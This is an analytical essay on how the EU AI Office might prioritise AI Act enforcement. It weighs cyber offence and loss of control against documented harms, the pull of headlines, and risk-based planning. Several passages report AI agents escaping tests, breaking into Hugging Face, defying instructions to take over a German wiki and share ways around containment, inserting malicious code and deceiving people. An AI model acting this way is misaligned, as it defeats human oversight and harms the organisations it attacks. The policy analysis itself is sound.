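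Supporters could reply that new capabilities still tend to appear first at the leading companies, so supervising those companies at least gives defenders time to fix their software. That is a good reply for cyber offence, but it's less convincing for loss of control, because each new developer of capable agents brings another set of tests that could fail. If open models do catch up, a plan built around ten companies will need revising within a few years.

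### Whether another authority could do it

Security agencies know more about hacking than the AI Office does, so perhaps they should take the lead on cyber offence. The obvious candidate is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, the powerful model that the EU waited months to test, and ENISA already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, Pisonero Hernández reports. Police forces can pursue people who use a model to commit crimes.

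None of these bodies can make a provider change its model under the AI Act. Anthropic chose to offer ENISA access, whereas the AI Office has been able to demand it since August. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a platform where infrastructure operators and public authorities can try out AI for defending their systems, due by the end of 2026. The Commission says in the Action Plan that this platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act. It wants a separate European centre to evaluate models, including their cyber capabilities, but not until 2027. For now, most of the leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU.

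The objection is partly right, because the AI Office would be poorly suited to finding software vulnerabilities or tracking criminal gangs. Its job is to check whether a provider has assessed what its model can do and put adequate safeguards in place, and to order changes if not. These checks matter most when a model acts on its own, because the police may then have no obvious suspect.

The office's mandate has a gap, though. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing, where this summer's breaches began. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the office can act only after containment has failed, which is a problem for people who want it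 to prevent such failures. The theory that Bloomberg's sources described, a failure to assess risks during internal research, would support their argument better.

### How fast capability is rising

The best evidence that capability is rising quickly comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human help. In this kind of research, a task's length normally means the time a skilled person would need to do it. According to the European Commission's summary of the results in its Action Plan, the length of task that the most advanced models can handle has been doubling over months rather than years, and the pace may be increasing.

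If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every six months, and today's best model can finish a two-hour task, the best model would manage an eight-hour task in a year and a 32-hour task in two. If the AI Office moved as slowly as the Commission did in its early cases against online platforms, several stronger models would have replaced the one under investigation before the case ended. This is a reason to look at how a company tests and contains its models in general, rather than at one model's behaviour, and to start before anyone is hurt.

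The trend comes from controlled tests, which usually give a model a clear goal and rarely include a security team that notices the intrusion and cuts it off. The results also depend on which tasks the testers chose. A real attack requires either someone who wants to carry it out and can get past the provider's safeguards, or a model that attacks without anyone intending it. Models can therefore do much better in tests from one year to the next while the damage from cyberattacks hardly changes.

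The Commission says AI is already making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more sophisticated, citing ENISA's October 2025 threat report. That report covers real attackers rather than laboratory tests, but it is older than the models now causing concern, and the Commission gives no figure for how much damage AI has added.

This summer's breaches show that the skills models display in tests can sometimes carry over to the real world. The models got into the systems of real organisations, and according to ECO, Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that agents had caused damage at other companies. But breaking into a software platform is far from shutting down a hospital, so while the incidents make the worst scenarios easier to believe, they are little help in estimating how likely those scenarios are.

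For loss of control, by contrast, the Commission cites no trend line, and most of what people know comes from tests that went wrong and near misses. One example became public in early September. According to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, thousands of OpenAI's agents had defied their instructions and taken over DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. They left about 18,000 messages there, sharing answers to test questions and ways around the barriers meant to contain them. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had received an incident report and that there had been "many losses of control recently". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen later told a conference that agents had escaped, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

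The 18,000 messages show how much agents can coordinate even when they are supposed to be under supervision. They are weak evidence of how much harm such agents could do, since the damage to a wiki is probably easy to reverse. A catastrophe would require much more capable agents to behave in the same way, stay out of reach once people had noticed, and gain access to something dangerous. Counting such incidents doesn't help much either, because companies that run more tests with more agents will have more escapes to report even if each agent is no harder to control than before.

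Cyber offence is therefore easier to defend as a starting point than loss of control, because there are measurements, real intrusions and identifiable victims. The case for loss of control depends much more on how bad an irreversible outcome would be. People who take that outcome seriously will treat failed tests as the only warnings they are likely to get, but those who doubt it is possible will find the failures merely embarrassing.

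### Risks without a warning shot

Touzet qualified her advice on cyber risk, telling Soares that regulators should not neglect other dangers, including biological risks and loss of control, simply because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. By the autumn there had arguably been several warning shots for loss of control, so biological risk is now the better test of whether a regulator acts on her caution.

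Her caution separates this view from a policy of reacting to incidents. An office that reacts would choose the break-in from the four files described earlier, since it is the one with an incident in it. Touzet's advice gives at least as good a reason to choose the very capable model with the thin safety report. She is concerned with what a model could do and whether its provider has prepared for it, and a break-in is only one way to discover that the provider hasn't.

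She also disagrees here with Virkkunen, who treated biological weapons and terrorism as dangers for later. Treating them that way could easily become a reason to ignore biological risks until there is an incident. A biological attack could kill many people before a regulator had begun to respond, so on this view the office has to check a company's biological safeguards even when they are not in the news.

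An outsider can't yet tell which approach the AI Office follows, because OpenAI and Anthropic would rank near the top under either. Its approach would be clearer if it opened a case about biological safeguards, or about a leading company whose agents had not escaped.

### What happens to the Act's other duties

The obvious objection to this view is that other duties might go unenforced. The office's first month was mildly reassuring. Shortly before the powers began, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to tackle issues such as safety and security first. It asked about safety and copyright in the same month, and according to Virkkunen's figures, twice as many companies got the copyright questions as got the safety ones. The office can request a missing training-data summary by letter, and it has a separate compliance team. According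 to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it also prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use formal powers where those are not enough. So the office could keep its few formal cases for cyber offence and loss of control and still press companies on their other duties.

Some duties take investigation to enforce. Harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights are systemic risks too, and a regulator can't assess either by asking for a missing document. It has to study how a model treats many different people, which requires the same scarce evaluators who would otherwise be testing it for cyber capabilities. If regulators always put cyber offence and loss of control first, they could put off investigating these other risks indefinitely.

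Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few companies is easier to defend on this point than a rule that ranks types of risk. Some of the companies with the most capable models also make the most widely used chatbots, so a team that concentrates on them could still investigate the case of users whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves. A team that works only on cyber offence and loss of control would have to leave that case alone.

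## The case for putting documented harm to people first

Some people think regulators should assign their scarce staff first to harm that is already happening to identifiable people. This includes sexualised deepfakes, chatbots that hurt children, discrimination, fraud, and the unlawful use of personal data or copyrighted work.

Hardly anyone who makes this case proposes a strict ranking. Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology comes close, but asks for a share of the staff to work on these harms rather than for the harms to come first. Most of the others have argued about what the law should say and who should have the power to enforce it, so their priorities are partly inferred from their complaints.

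### Who holds this view

Forty organisations signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which asked EU lawmakers to reject the AI Act amendments that later took effect in July 2026. Its main warning about enforcement was that bodies protecting fundamental rights would lose some of their power to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions. Without those documents, it is very hard to show that a system in a school or a police force discriminates.

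EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, signed that letter and also wants the people most at risk to have a say in enforcement. In April, 35 organisations and researchers complained in EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that the AI Office had not said clearly when it would set up the Forum, the only formal channel for civil society to take part in implementing the Act. The Forum has since met twice. In November its members elected Lazaro Cabrera as one of two co-chairs and discussed either AI agents or AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners), according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

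In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb complains that data protection authorities don't enforce the law enough and that courts show limited interest. The group now sees collective redress, in which an organisation brings a claim for many people, as its main new approach. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though that alone doesn't establish which harms should come first.

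The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a different kind of support. They published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that governments need a stronger justification for restricting companies over anticipated harm than over demonstrated harm. They also object to putting the burden on companies that make tools when other people misuse them, whereas the rights groups want companies to have more duties.

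Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk of cyberattack. But because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, they would rather spend money on defences than on keeping models away from attackers. An AI regulator can do little to build those defences, so their argument weakens the case for a cyber-first policy more than it supports pursuing deepfakes. It also leaves room for checking a thin safety report, since they count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate support.

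### Proof and remedies

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as a child murderer with a 21-year sentence. noyb's *AI hallucinations* points out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to make sure the personal data they produce are accurate. A regulator can prove the breach with little more than ChatGPT's answer and the facts of Holmen's life, and doesn't need test records from the company.

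The cause of an injury or a death is harder to prove. Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the company behind Character.AI was accused of being responsible for the suicide of a 14-year-old American who had talked to the chatbot at length about killing himself. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry that November. In July 2026 it fined the company €158,000 and gave it 120 days to improve its age checks. The Garante's other objections included a privacy notice that Italian users could read only in English for more than a year, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*.

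The Garante could prove these breaches without deciding whether a chatbot had caused a death. But a privacy notice in the wrong language is very different from the harm that worried people. A regulator that pursues documented harm may often end up punishing the most closely related breach it can prove.

Outsiders can check some of the remedies. After a Canadian investigation, OpenAI agreed to tell people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. Anyone can open the site and look for the notice. OpenAI also has to confirm to the regulators that it has protected retired datasets against reuse, which outsiders can't check by visiting the site.

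Holmen's case has the same difficulty. ChatGPT stopped repeating the falsehood after an update, but he and noyb still fear that the model has retained it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*.

Supporters also worry about who is left without help when a regulator passes over a case. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into usually has engineers and lawyers, but a teenager or a rejected job applicant has neither and may have nobody else to take up their case.

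That is a good reason to help them, but a regulator can't use it to judge how large each harm is. The Amnesty letter, for example, names biometric identification and AI in schools as dangers without estimating how many people they have hurt. Complaint numbers are a poor substitute for such estimates. If an office received 500 complaints about companion chatbots one year and 1,000 the next, the harm might have doubled, or more people might have found the complaint form because a charity linked to it on its website.

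A better way to count sexualised deepfakes would be to take a random sample of the images a tool produced in a given month, count those that undress a real person, and scale up. The estimate would still depend on the definition of a sexualised deepfake and on whether the sample included private images. Without such counts, supporters of putting documented harm first can show that a harm is real much more easily than they can show that it is larger than another.

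### A complaint about a chatbot app

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), ordered the company behind an app for creating chatbots to comply with the GDPR. The APD's *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD* doesn't name the company. The case began with a complaint that the company had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train and run its chatbots.

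This was probably *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), since that complaint describes the same kind of app. Dewitte and De Ketelaere submitted it to the same authority on 15 April 2023, so if it is the same complaint, the case took three years and seven months. The complainants couldn't see from outside exactly what the company did with conversations, so they asked the authority's inspectors to find out.

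The authority held that the company could lawfully train on ordinary chats because it had a legitimate interest in improving its chatbots, users could reasonably expect this, and there were safeguards. But the company needed explicit consent to train on sensitive information, such as details about health, sexual orientation or religion, and didn't have it. The company had also told users too little about both kinds of data.

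The company received a reprimand and four months to fix its handling of sensitive data. If it missed that deadline, it would have to pay €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, or about €730,000 if both continued for a year. The authority chose an order over a harsher measure partly because the company had corrected its privacy policy on ordinary chats during the case. Either side had 30 days to appeal, so the decision was not yet final in early December.

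If this is the Chai case, the complainants got less than they wanted. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* says their complaint centred on the company's failure to assess risks to users, and also asked for proper age checks. The authority's announcement mentions neither. Dewitte had already criticised regulators for focusing on superficial problems that a company can patch. He and his colleague also complained to Belgium's consumer authority, because data protection law covers only part of what can go wrong with such a product.

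The Canadian case was slow too. It began with a complaint in April 2023, and four privacy regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to the OIPC of Alberta (2026), one of the four. By then OpenAI had retired the models with which it broke the law.

Cases like these can still help regulators build skill and set precedents. Other chatbot companies now know that one European authority accepts training on ordinary chats but requires explicit consent for sensitive ones. But a precedent lasts only if it survives in court, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

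### Harm that nobody reports

The best reply to this view is that people can't complain about harm they don't know about or that hasn't happened yet. An applicant rejected by biased software sees only the rejection, and the future victims of a biological attack can't file a complaint now. Regulators also can't count on companies to protect these people unprompted. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

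Organised groups can fill part of the gap. Dewitte and De Ketelaere tested the Chai app's chatbots and gave the authority a record of the data traffic from its iPhone version, which few ordinary users would have known how to do. But groups with the time and skill to complain also influence what regulators work on.

The Belgian data protection authority dismissed a complaint about a cookie banner on the website of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, because it thought noyb was driving the complaint rather than the person noyb represented. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, published a decision requiring it to examine the complaint, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*. People have a right to complain about cookie banners, but few would put them ahead of a chatbot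 that harms children. An authority that only works through its complaints isn't necessarily putting the worst documented harm first.

### How authorities can divide the work

Supporters can answer that the AI Office doesn't have to deal with every harm itself. Data protection authorities can handle personal data, consumer authorities can handle unsafe or misleading products, and national AI authorities supervise most AI systems. Regulators were doing much of this work before ChatGPT. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that they had for years applied existing rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits.

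X's agent, Grok Bot, began collecting personal data for AI training in late October 2026. Ireland's data protection authority asked X to stop using the data, and X agreed within weeks, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which relays a Politico report.

But this answer supports the opposing case at least as much. If the Irish authority can protect people's data, the AI Office has more reason to keep its few model evaluators for cyber offence and loss of control, which nobody else can investigate under the AI Act. Supporters of putting documented harm first who want the evaluators' time have to show that the other authorities can't or won't do their share.

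They have some evidence, including noyb's complaint about weak enforcement and a civil-society letter in which epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group, warns that national authorities can't do their job under the Act without enough powers and resources. The July amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit, to December 2027 or later. Until then, someone who suspects discrimination has to rely mostly on older laws.

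The claim is stronger for systems that the AI Office alone supervises under the Act, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the model. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, wanted the law to set clear limits on that exclusive role and the office to coordinate closely with data protection authorities where privacy is at risk. If ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves, a data protection authority could examine how OpenAI had used their conversations, but a national AI authority would generally have to leave the AI Act case to the AI Office.

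Some checks on chatbots would take very little staff time. Since August, providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that two chatbots on Character.AI told a researcher in November that they were human. An official could repeat the test in a few minutes, though the chatbots' answers don't prove a breach, because a notice elsewhere on the screen might be enough.

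### Documented harm and the news

A regulator that puts documented harm first can still be influenced by headlines. According to the EDPB's *AI*, the Garante opened its case against Replika, another companion chatbot, on its own initiative after press reports. The case ended in a €5 million fine. Even the Chai complaint came during a surge of media attention to companion chatbots, by Dewitte's account.

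The sexualised images made with Grok drew in far more regulators. In January 2026, while the scandal was in the news, the European Commission and authorities in Australia, Indonesia, India, South Korea and Canada acted against X, according to Buza and Deeg (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Buza and Giardini (2026) report in the following month's edition that Brazil also took action over the images.

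The seventh regulator to act against X probably achieved less than it could have by investigating a similar tool that no newspaper had covered, even though the harm was serious and each authority had its own public to protect. Enforcement driven by headlines is especially likely to miss discrimination, because a rejected loan application gives reporters no shocking image to publish and the applicant may never learn that software was involved.

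## The case for and against reacting to high-profile incidents

A regulator that has decided to prioritise cyber offence or harm to identifiable people may still not know what to do when one incident dominates the news for a fortnight. Some people think it should respond quickly, because the chance to act won't last. Others think the weeks after a high-profile incident are a bad time to choose a case.

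### Reasons to react

A widely reported incident is often easier to investigate than an obscure one. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's July statement, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and told the police before anyone knew OpenAI's models were responsible. Otherwise, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. An investigator who starts early can also question engineers while they still remember what they did, and request records before anyone deletes them.

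The Alliance's complaint about Europe's "silence" comes from the same statement. A regulator's silence matters more after a famous breach than after an obscure one, because every other provider knows about the breach and can see whether the regulator responds. If it doesn't, they may conclude that nobody enforces the rules, though that doesn't show how much they would change their behaviour.

However, the Alliance mostly wanted support rather than enforcement. It asked for official guidance on which AI models small firms could safely use to defend themselves, and for public money to build European ones. It also suspected OpenAI of publicising the breach to promote its model. That would be a risky way to advertise, but companies have some control over which of their incidents become well known, so a regulator that follows the news gives them some control over which incidents it pursues.

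Supporters of reacting also say that regulators owe the public an answer. People can't inspect these models themselves, and they pay a regulator to do it for them. But the AI Office could answer the public without opening formal proceedings, by saying what it has asked the company and when it expects to report back.

Political scientists have a well-known defence of waiting for outsiders to report problems. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) examined why the US Congress seemed to do so little to monitor federal agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress routinely checks what agencies are doing, from "fire alarms", in which it steps in when citizens and interest groups complain. They argued that Congress could control agencies through fire alarms without much visible effort, partly because an agency that expects complaints will behave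 better.

"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" (1984) distinguishes between routinely searching for problems, as a police patrol does, and responding when others raise an alarm. The paper is about Congress overseeing agencies, but its reasoning applies fairly well to agencies overseeing companies. The AI Office has too few people to patrol everything, and a front-page incident is about the most visible alarm it can receive.

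People who raise alarms usually want something. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that such people are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. She summarises a later model in which Congress can believe a source that has given something up to speak, would suffer for lying, or is known to want the same things as Congress. OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked Hugging Face is credible because it was embarrassing. Its explanation of why the agents got out deserves more suspicion, because the company has a reason to make itself look careful.

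Politicians may also prefer responding to alarms for reasons largely unrelated to finding the worst problems. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that routine monitoring takes time and brings members of Congress little electoral reward, while responding to an alarm "grabs headlines".

The remaining argument for reacting is that political support for hard cases fades. Coffee (2012) makes this argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, which discusses the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Investors are numerous and badly organised, while banks are well funded and work together, so banks usually win arguments about regulation. A crisis interrupts this by encouraging ambitious politicians to organise investors. When the crisis fades, the industry recovers its influence. Officials then implement the new law half-heartedly, enforcement becomes "tepid", and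 lawmakers start to weaken what they passed. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

The AI Office could face something similar. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. A case against OpenAI would probably provoke the same reaction, and the Commission may withstand it more easily while people remember what OpenAI's agents did.

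Public anger is more useful for opening a hard case than for finishing one. If the case takes more than a year, most of the public support will be gone by the time the Commission has to decide on a fine.

### How alarm can feed on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the best-known account of how public alarm can mislead a regulator. The account starts with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A danger therefore seems more likely after a vivid event.

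People who know little about a danger see that others are worried and reasonably treat that as evidence that it is serious. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because dissent would make them look callous. As more people express alarm and fewer question it, the danger looks increasingly well established, even if nobody has learned anything new about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. They call those who deliberately set one off, whether activists, companies or officials, "availability entrepreneurs".

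Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in early 1978 that these levels were not threatening, but neither the state nor the federal government tried to reassure residents at that stage, probably because officials expected the worry to die down.

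That June a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the stories and began going door to door with a petition. Her neighbours had little information and learned from one another. The local health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it didn't explain what its figures meant, and the figures reassured nobody.

In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor was in a close race for re-election, and residents were shouting that he was a murderer. He agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. President Carter also declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence were suggesting that the danger was exaggerated, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked fierce criticism.

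In 1980, the New York Times ran a front-page story about a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it as flawed. The governor's panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this made almost no difference. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion for the cleanups.

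Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. They think the money spent in response could have saved far more lives elsewhere, since tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year and got much less government attention. An AI regulator faces the same problem on a smaller scale whenever it has only one team free and assigns it to the famous case.

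Still, the waste at Love Canal was real. The chemical company's parent paid $20 million to settle with most of the residents, and the EPA was already drafting a clean-up law before the story became national news. Kuran and Sunstein also say they picked examples that illustrate their theory well, so those examples don't show how often public alarm is misplaced. They accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing governments to face problems they have neglected.

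Some experimental evidence suggests that people give little weight to probability when a risk is vivid. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report that people offered about the same amount of money to remove a vividly described cancer risk from their drinking water even when the risk varied tenfold. A regulator whose staff thought this way would react similarly to a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

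For the AI breaches of 2026, the greater danger is probably that officials don't feel free to disagree about priorities, rather than that they believe something false. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but an official who thought the team should work on hiring discrimination instead might not have wanted to say so in September. Kuran and Sunstein describe a similar case after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996. Officials apparently doubted that terrorists were responsible but took the idea seriously in public, because denying it would have looked reckless. A White House commission proposed extensive security measures 45 days after it was created.

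Love Canal gives some support to people who criticize regulators for staying silent. The authorities said little at first, and residents drew their own conclusions from the silence. If the AI Office explains early what it knows and doesn't know, it may find it easier to decide later not to pursue a case.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that lawmakers do their worst work after a crisis, because they have to be seen "doing something" before anyone understands what went wrong. So they turn to proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for quite different problems. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, for example, Congress required companies to have independent audit committees, although academic research gave little reason to think such committees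 prevented audit failures.

Such laws are also hard to correct. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one of the auditing requirements it passed after those scandals. Romano therefore wants laws made in a crisis to expire unless lawmakers review and renew them. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) develops this proposal further.

Coffee and Romano agree that major financial laws tend to follow crises, but disagree about what would happen if lawmakers waited. Romano expects better laws because Congress would know more, while Coffee expects none because the banks would have regained control by then. Coffee accepts that reforms passed in a crisis have flaws, but says the flaws usually disappear quickly as the industry pushes back. His example is Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay, which regulators relaxed within two years. Romano's example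 took eight years, so the speed seems to depend on the rule.

Both may exaggerate how much depends on crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) argues that many kinds of unpredictable events lead to financial laws, and that the coalitions behind those laws are fragile. The EU passed the AI Act without an AI disaster to respond to, which is hard to explain with any theory that requires a crisis.

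Romano and Coffee write about legislation, so only parts of their arguments apply to choosing cases. A law binds a whole industry for years, whereas an investigation tries to find out what happened, and a regulator can close it if the suspicion proves wrong. Romano's warning is therefore a poor reason to put off sending questions in the first fortnight, but a much better reason to wait before deciding which duty the company broke or what it must change, especially when the company may not yet have sent its root-cause analysis.

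Coffee's argument applies less well to the start of a case, because the AI Office already has its powers and doesn't need a new parliamentary majority each time it uses them. But it does need money for more staff and political leaders who will put up with foreign pressure, so his prediction of tepid enforcement is still a concern. A regulator could guard against it by finishing its existing cases as well as opening new ones quickly.

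### Whether agencies follow publicity

Researchers have found that bad publicity affects what regulators do, though they have mostly studied publicity about the regulators themselves. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, measured how long two drug-enforcement divisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to decide on warning letters, which tell companies that the agency believes they have broken its rules. They compared those times with how the media covered the agency's work to protect consumers.

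The FDA acted faster when coverage was more critical and slower when it was more positive. The size of the effect depended on how prominent the coverage was. Nearly all the criticism was that the FDA enforced too little, so sending letters faster was an obvious way to answer it.

The study examines how quickly the FDA decided and doesn't establish that publicity changed which companies the agency pursued. A serious drug scandal could also produce both bad press and unusually clear violations, and the clear violations would speed up the letters even if the agency ignored the press.

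A later study of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, largely avoids this second problem. James Blann and Roger White describe it in *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In April 2010 an internal watchdog revealed that 33 SEC employees and contractors, including some in six of the agency's 11 regional offices, had regularly viewed pornography at work. The scandal had nothing to do with any company's behavior, so Blann and White could compare those six offices with the other five from 2008 to 2013 to see how embarrassment alone affected enforcement.

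In the quarter when the scandal broke, the six offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies than the comparison would predict, or roughly five each instead of two. New investigations surged again a year later, when a court made the SEC name the offices, and both surges lasted about one quarter. The offices also seem to have sped up serious accounting cases they had already started.

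The public couldn't see how many investigations each office opened, but the SEC's leaders could, and Congress could pressure them. Blann and White infer that the offices were trying to satisfy the people above them. If the AI Office works the same way, a hostile question in the European Parliament may influence it more than a month of newspaper stories.

Nobody knows whether the extra investigations were good ones that the offices had neglected or weak ones opened for show. They did some harm to the companies either way. Earlier research that Blann and White cite found that a firm's shares typically lost about 10% of their value when an SEC investigation became public.

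The FDA may show the same caution when it approves medical devices. *Regulatory Balancing Acts*, which covers FDA decisions from 2002 to 2021, finds that companies that lobby usually get approval faster, but the effect can reverse after a product recall. The reversal may be sensible, because a recall is also evidence about the company.

These studies make it hard to believe that a regulator is immune to pressure just because its staff are experts. However, none of them tests whether headlines decide which company an agency investigates.

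### The confidential-report test

Officials can check whether they are reacting to the facts or to the headlines by asking whether they would have opened the case if they had learned the same facts from a confidential report.

If OpenAI had told the AI Office privately that hundreds of its agents had escaped a closed test and broken into another company's servers, and no journalist had ever found out, an office that took loss of control at all seriously would still want to investigate. The Anthropic case is less clear. Its models reached the internet only because of a contractor's mistake, and an office might reasonably have settled that with a few letters. If it would have done so without the publicity, it shouldn't open formal proceedings just because the story is famous.

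The test lets a regulator learn about incidents from the press and consider anything that publicity has changed in the world. A confidential report could also have included attacks copied from press coverage, new victims who have come forward, or the fact that other regulators are already dealing with the problem. Officials must ignore the number of articles, angry questions from politicians and how bad it would look to do nothing.

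Reacting to a high-profile incident has some value because other companies are watching how the regulator responds. If pursuing either of two cases would prevent about the same amount of harm, the regulator may as well take the famous one, and it should record that this was the reason. But publicity shouldn't lift a case over another that would prevent much more harm. When the regulator doesn't pursue a famous incident, it can avoid much of the problem of seeming silent by speaking publicly.

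A harder problem is that people are bad at knowing what they would have done. By the time an official applies the test, she has read the headlines and can easily persuade herself that they made no difference. The office could avoid this by giving every incident report a priority score when it arrives, before the press has the story. If the office gives a report three out of ten in the first week, the story reaches the front pages in the second, and the office opens a case in the third without having learned anything new, the headlines almost certainly made the difference. If OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early, as officials say, the office could have set a priority in July.

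Regulators could also ask whether they would investigate incidents the press has not covered if those incidents made the headlines. If a week of front-page coverage would lead a regulator to investigate a chatbot that encouraged several users to harm themselves, even though the facts were the same, the regulator already has enough reason to investigate now.

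## The case for planned supervision with published priorities

A regulator can score an incident report before the incident makes headlines only if it has already decided what deserves a high score. Supporters of planned supervision think it should also assign most of its staff before anything goes wrong, starting with the problems and companies it considers riskiest. They want it to publish its criteria so that anyone can check whether it follows them.

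The idea comes from regulators in older fields. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, argued in *The Regulatory Craft* (2000) that regulators should pick important problems and fix them rather than judge themselves by how many inspections they do. The businessman Philip Hampton reviewed 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities for the British government, and his report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), recommended that they all base enforcement on a comprehensive risk assessment and inspect no business without a reason. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gave similar advice in its 2014 principles on enforcement and inspections. Baldwin and Black (2016) likewise say regulators should focus on the most serious risks to their goals.

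Although Hampton's job was to reduce the burden on businesses, his figures also help the case for strict supervision of AI companies, because they show how badly inspectors can spend their time without a plan. In 2002–03, trading standards officers, who check shops and traders for local councils, made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises and more than 72,000 of low-risk ones. They still missed 40% of the high-risk premises.

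### A programme from start to finish

If the AI Office wanted a plan for 2027, it would begin by listing the problems it wants to reduce. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, explain that regulators who work this way start from risks rather than rules because they could never enforce every rule at every firm. Sparrow wanted them to define each problem precisely. A team can't work on something as broad as "cyber offence", but it could fix "models reach the open internet during tests that should be closed".

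The list also has to be short. Hampton found that when a British ministry drew up the government's priorities for trading standards departments, it listed 59, all of them as top priorities.

The AI Office has the beginnings of a list of priorities. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's experts met on 23 November to plan work on model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These subjects are still broad, and someone would have to narrow them to specific problems.

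Next, the office would score the risks. Most regulators roughly multiply how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. They also score the danger of the business separately from how well its managers control that danger. An AI regulator could score what a company's models can do separately from its safeguards. Portugal's environmental regulator multiplies its score for management by three, to give companies a reason to improve. Canada's banking regulator asks its staff to record whether each risk is rising or falling and over what period, which would be useful for models that change every few months.

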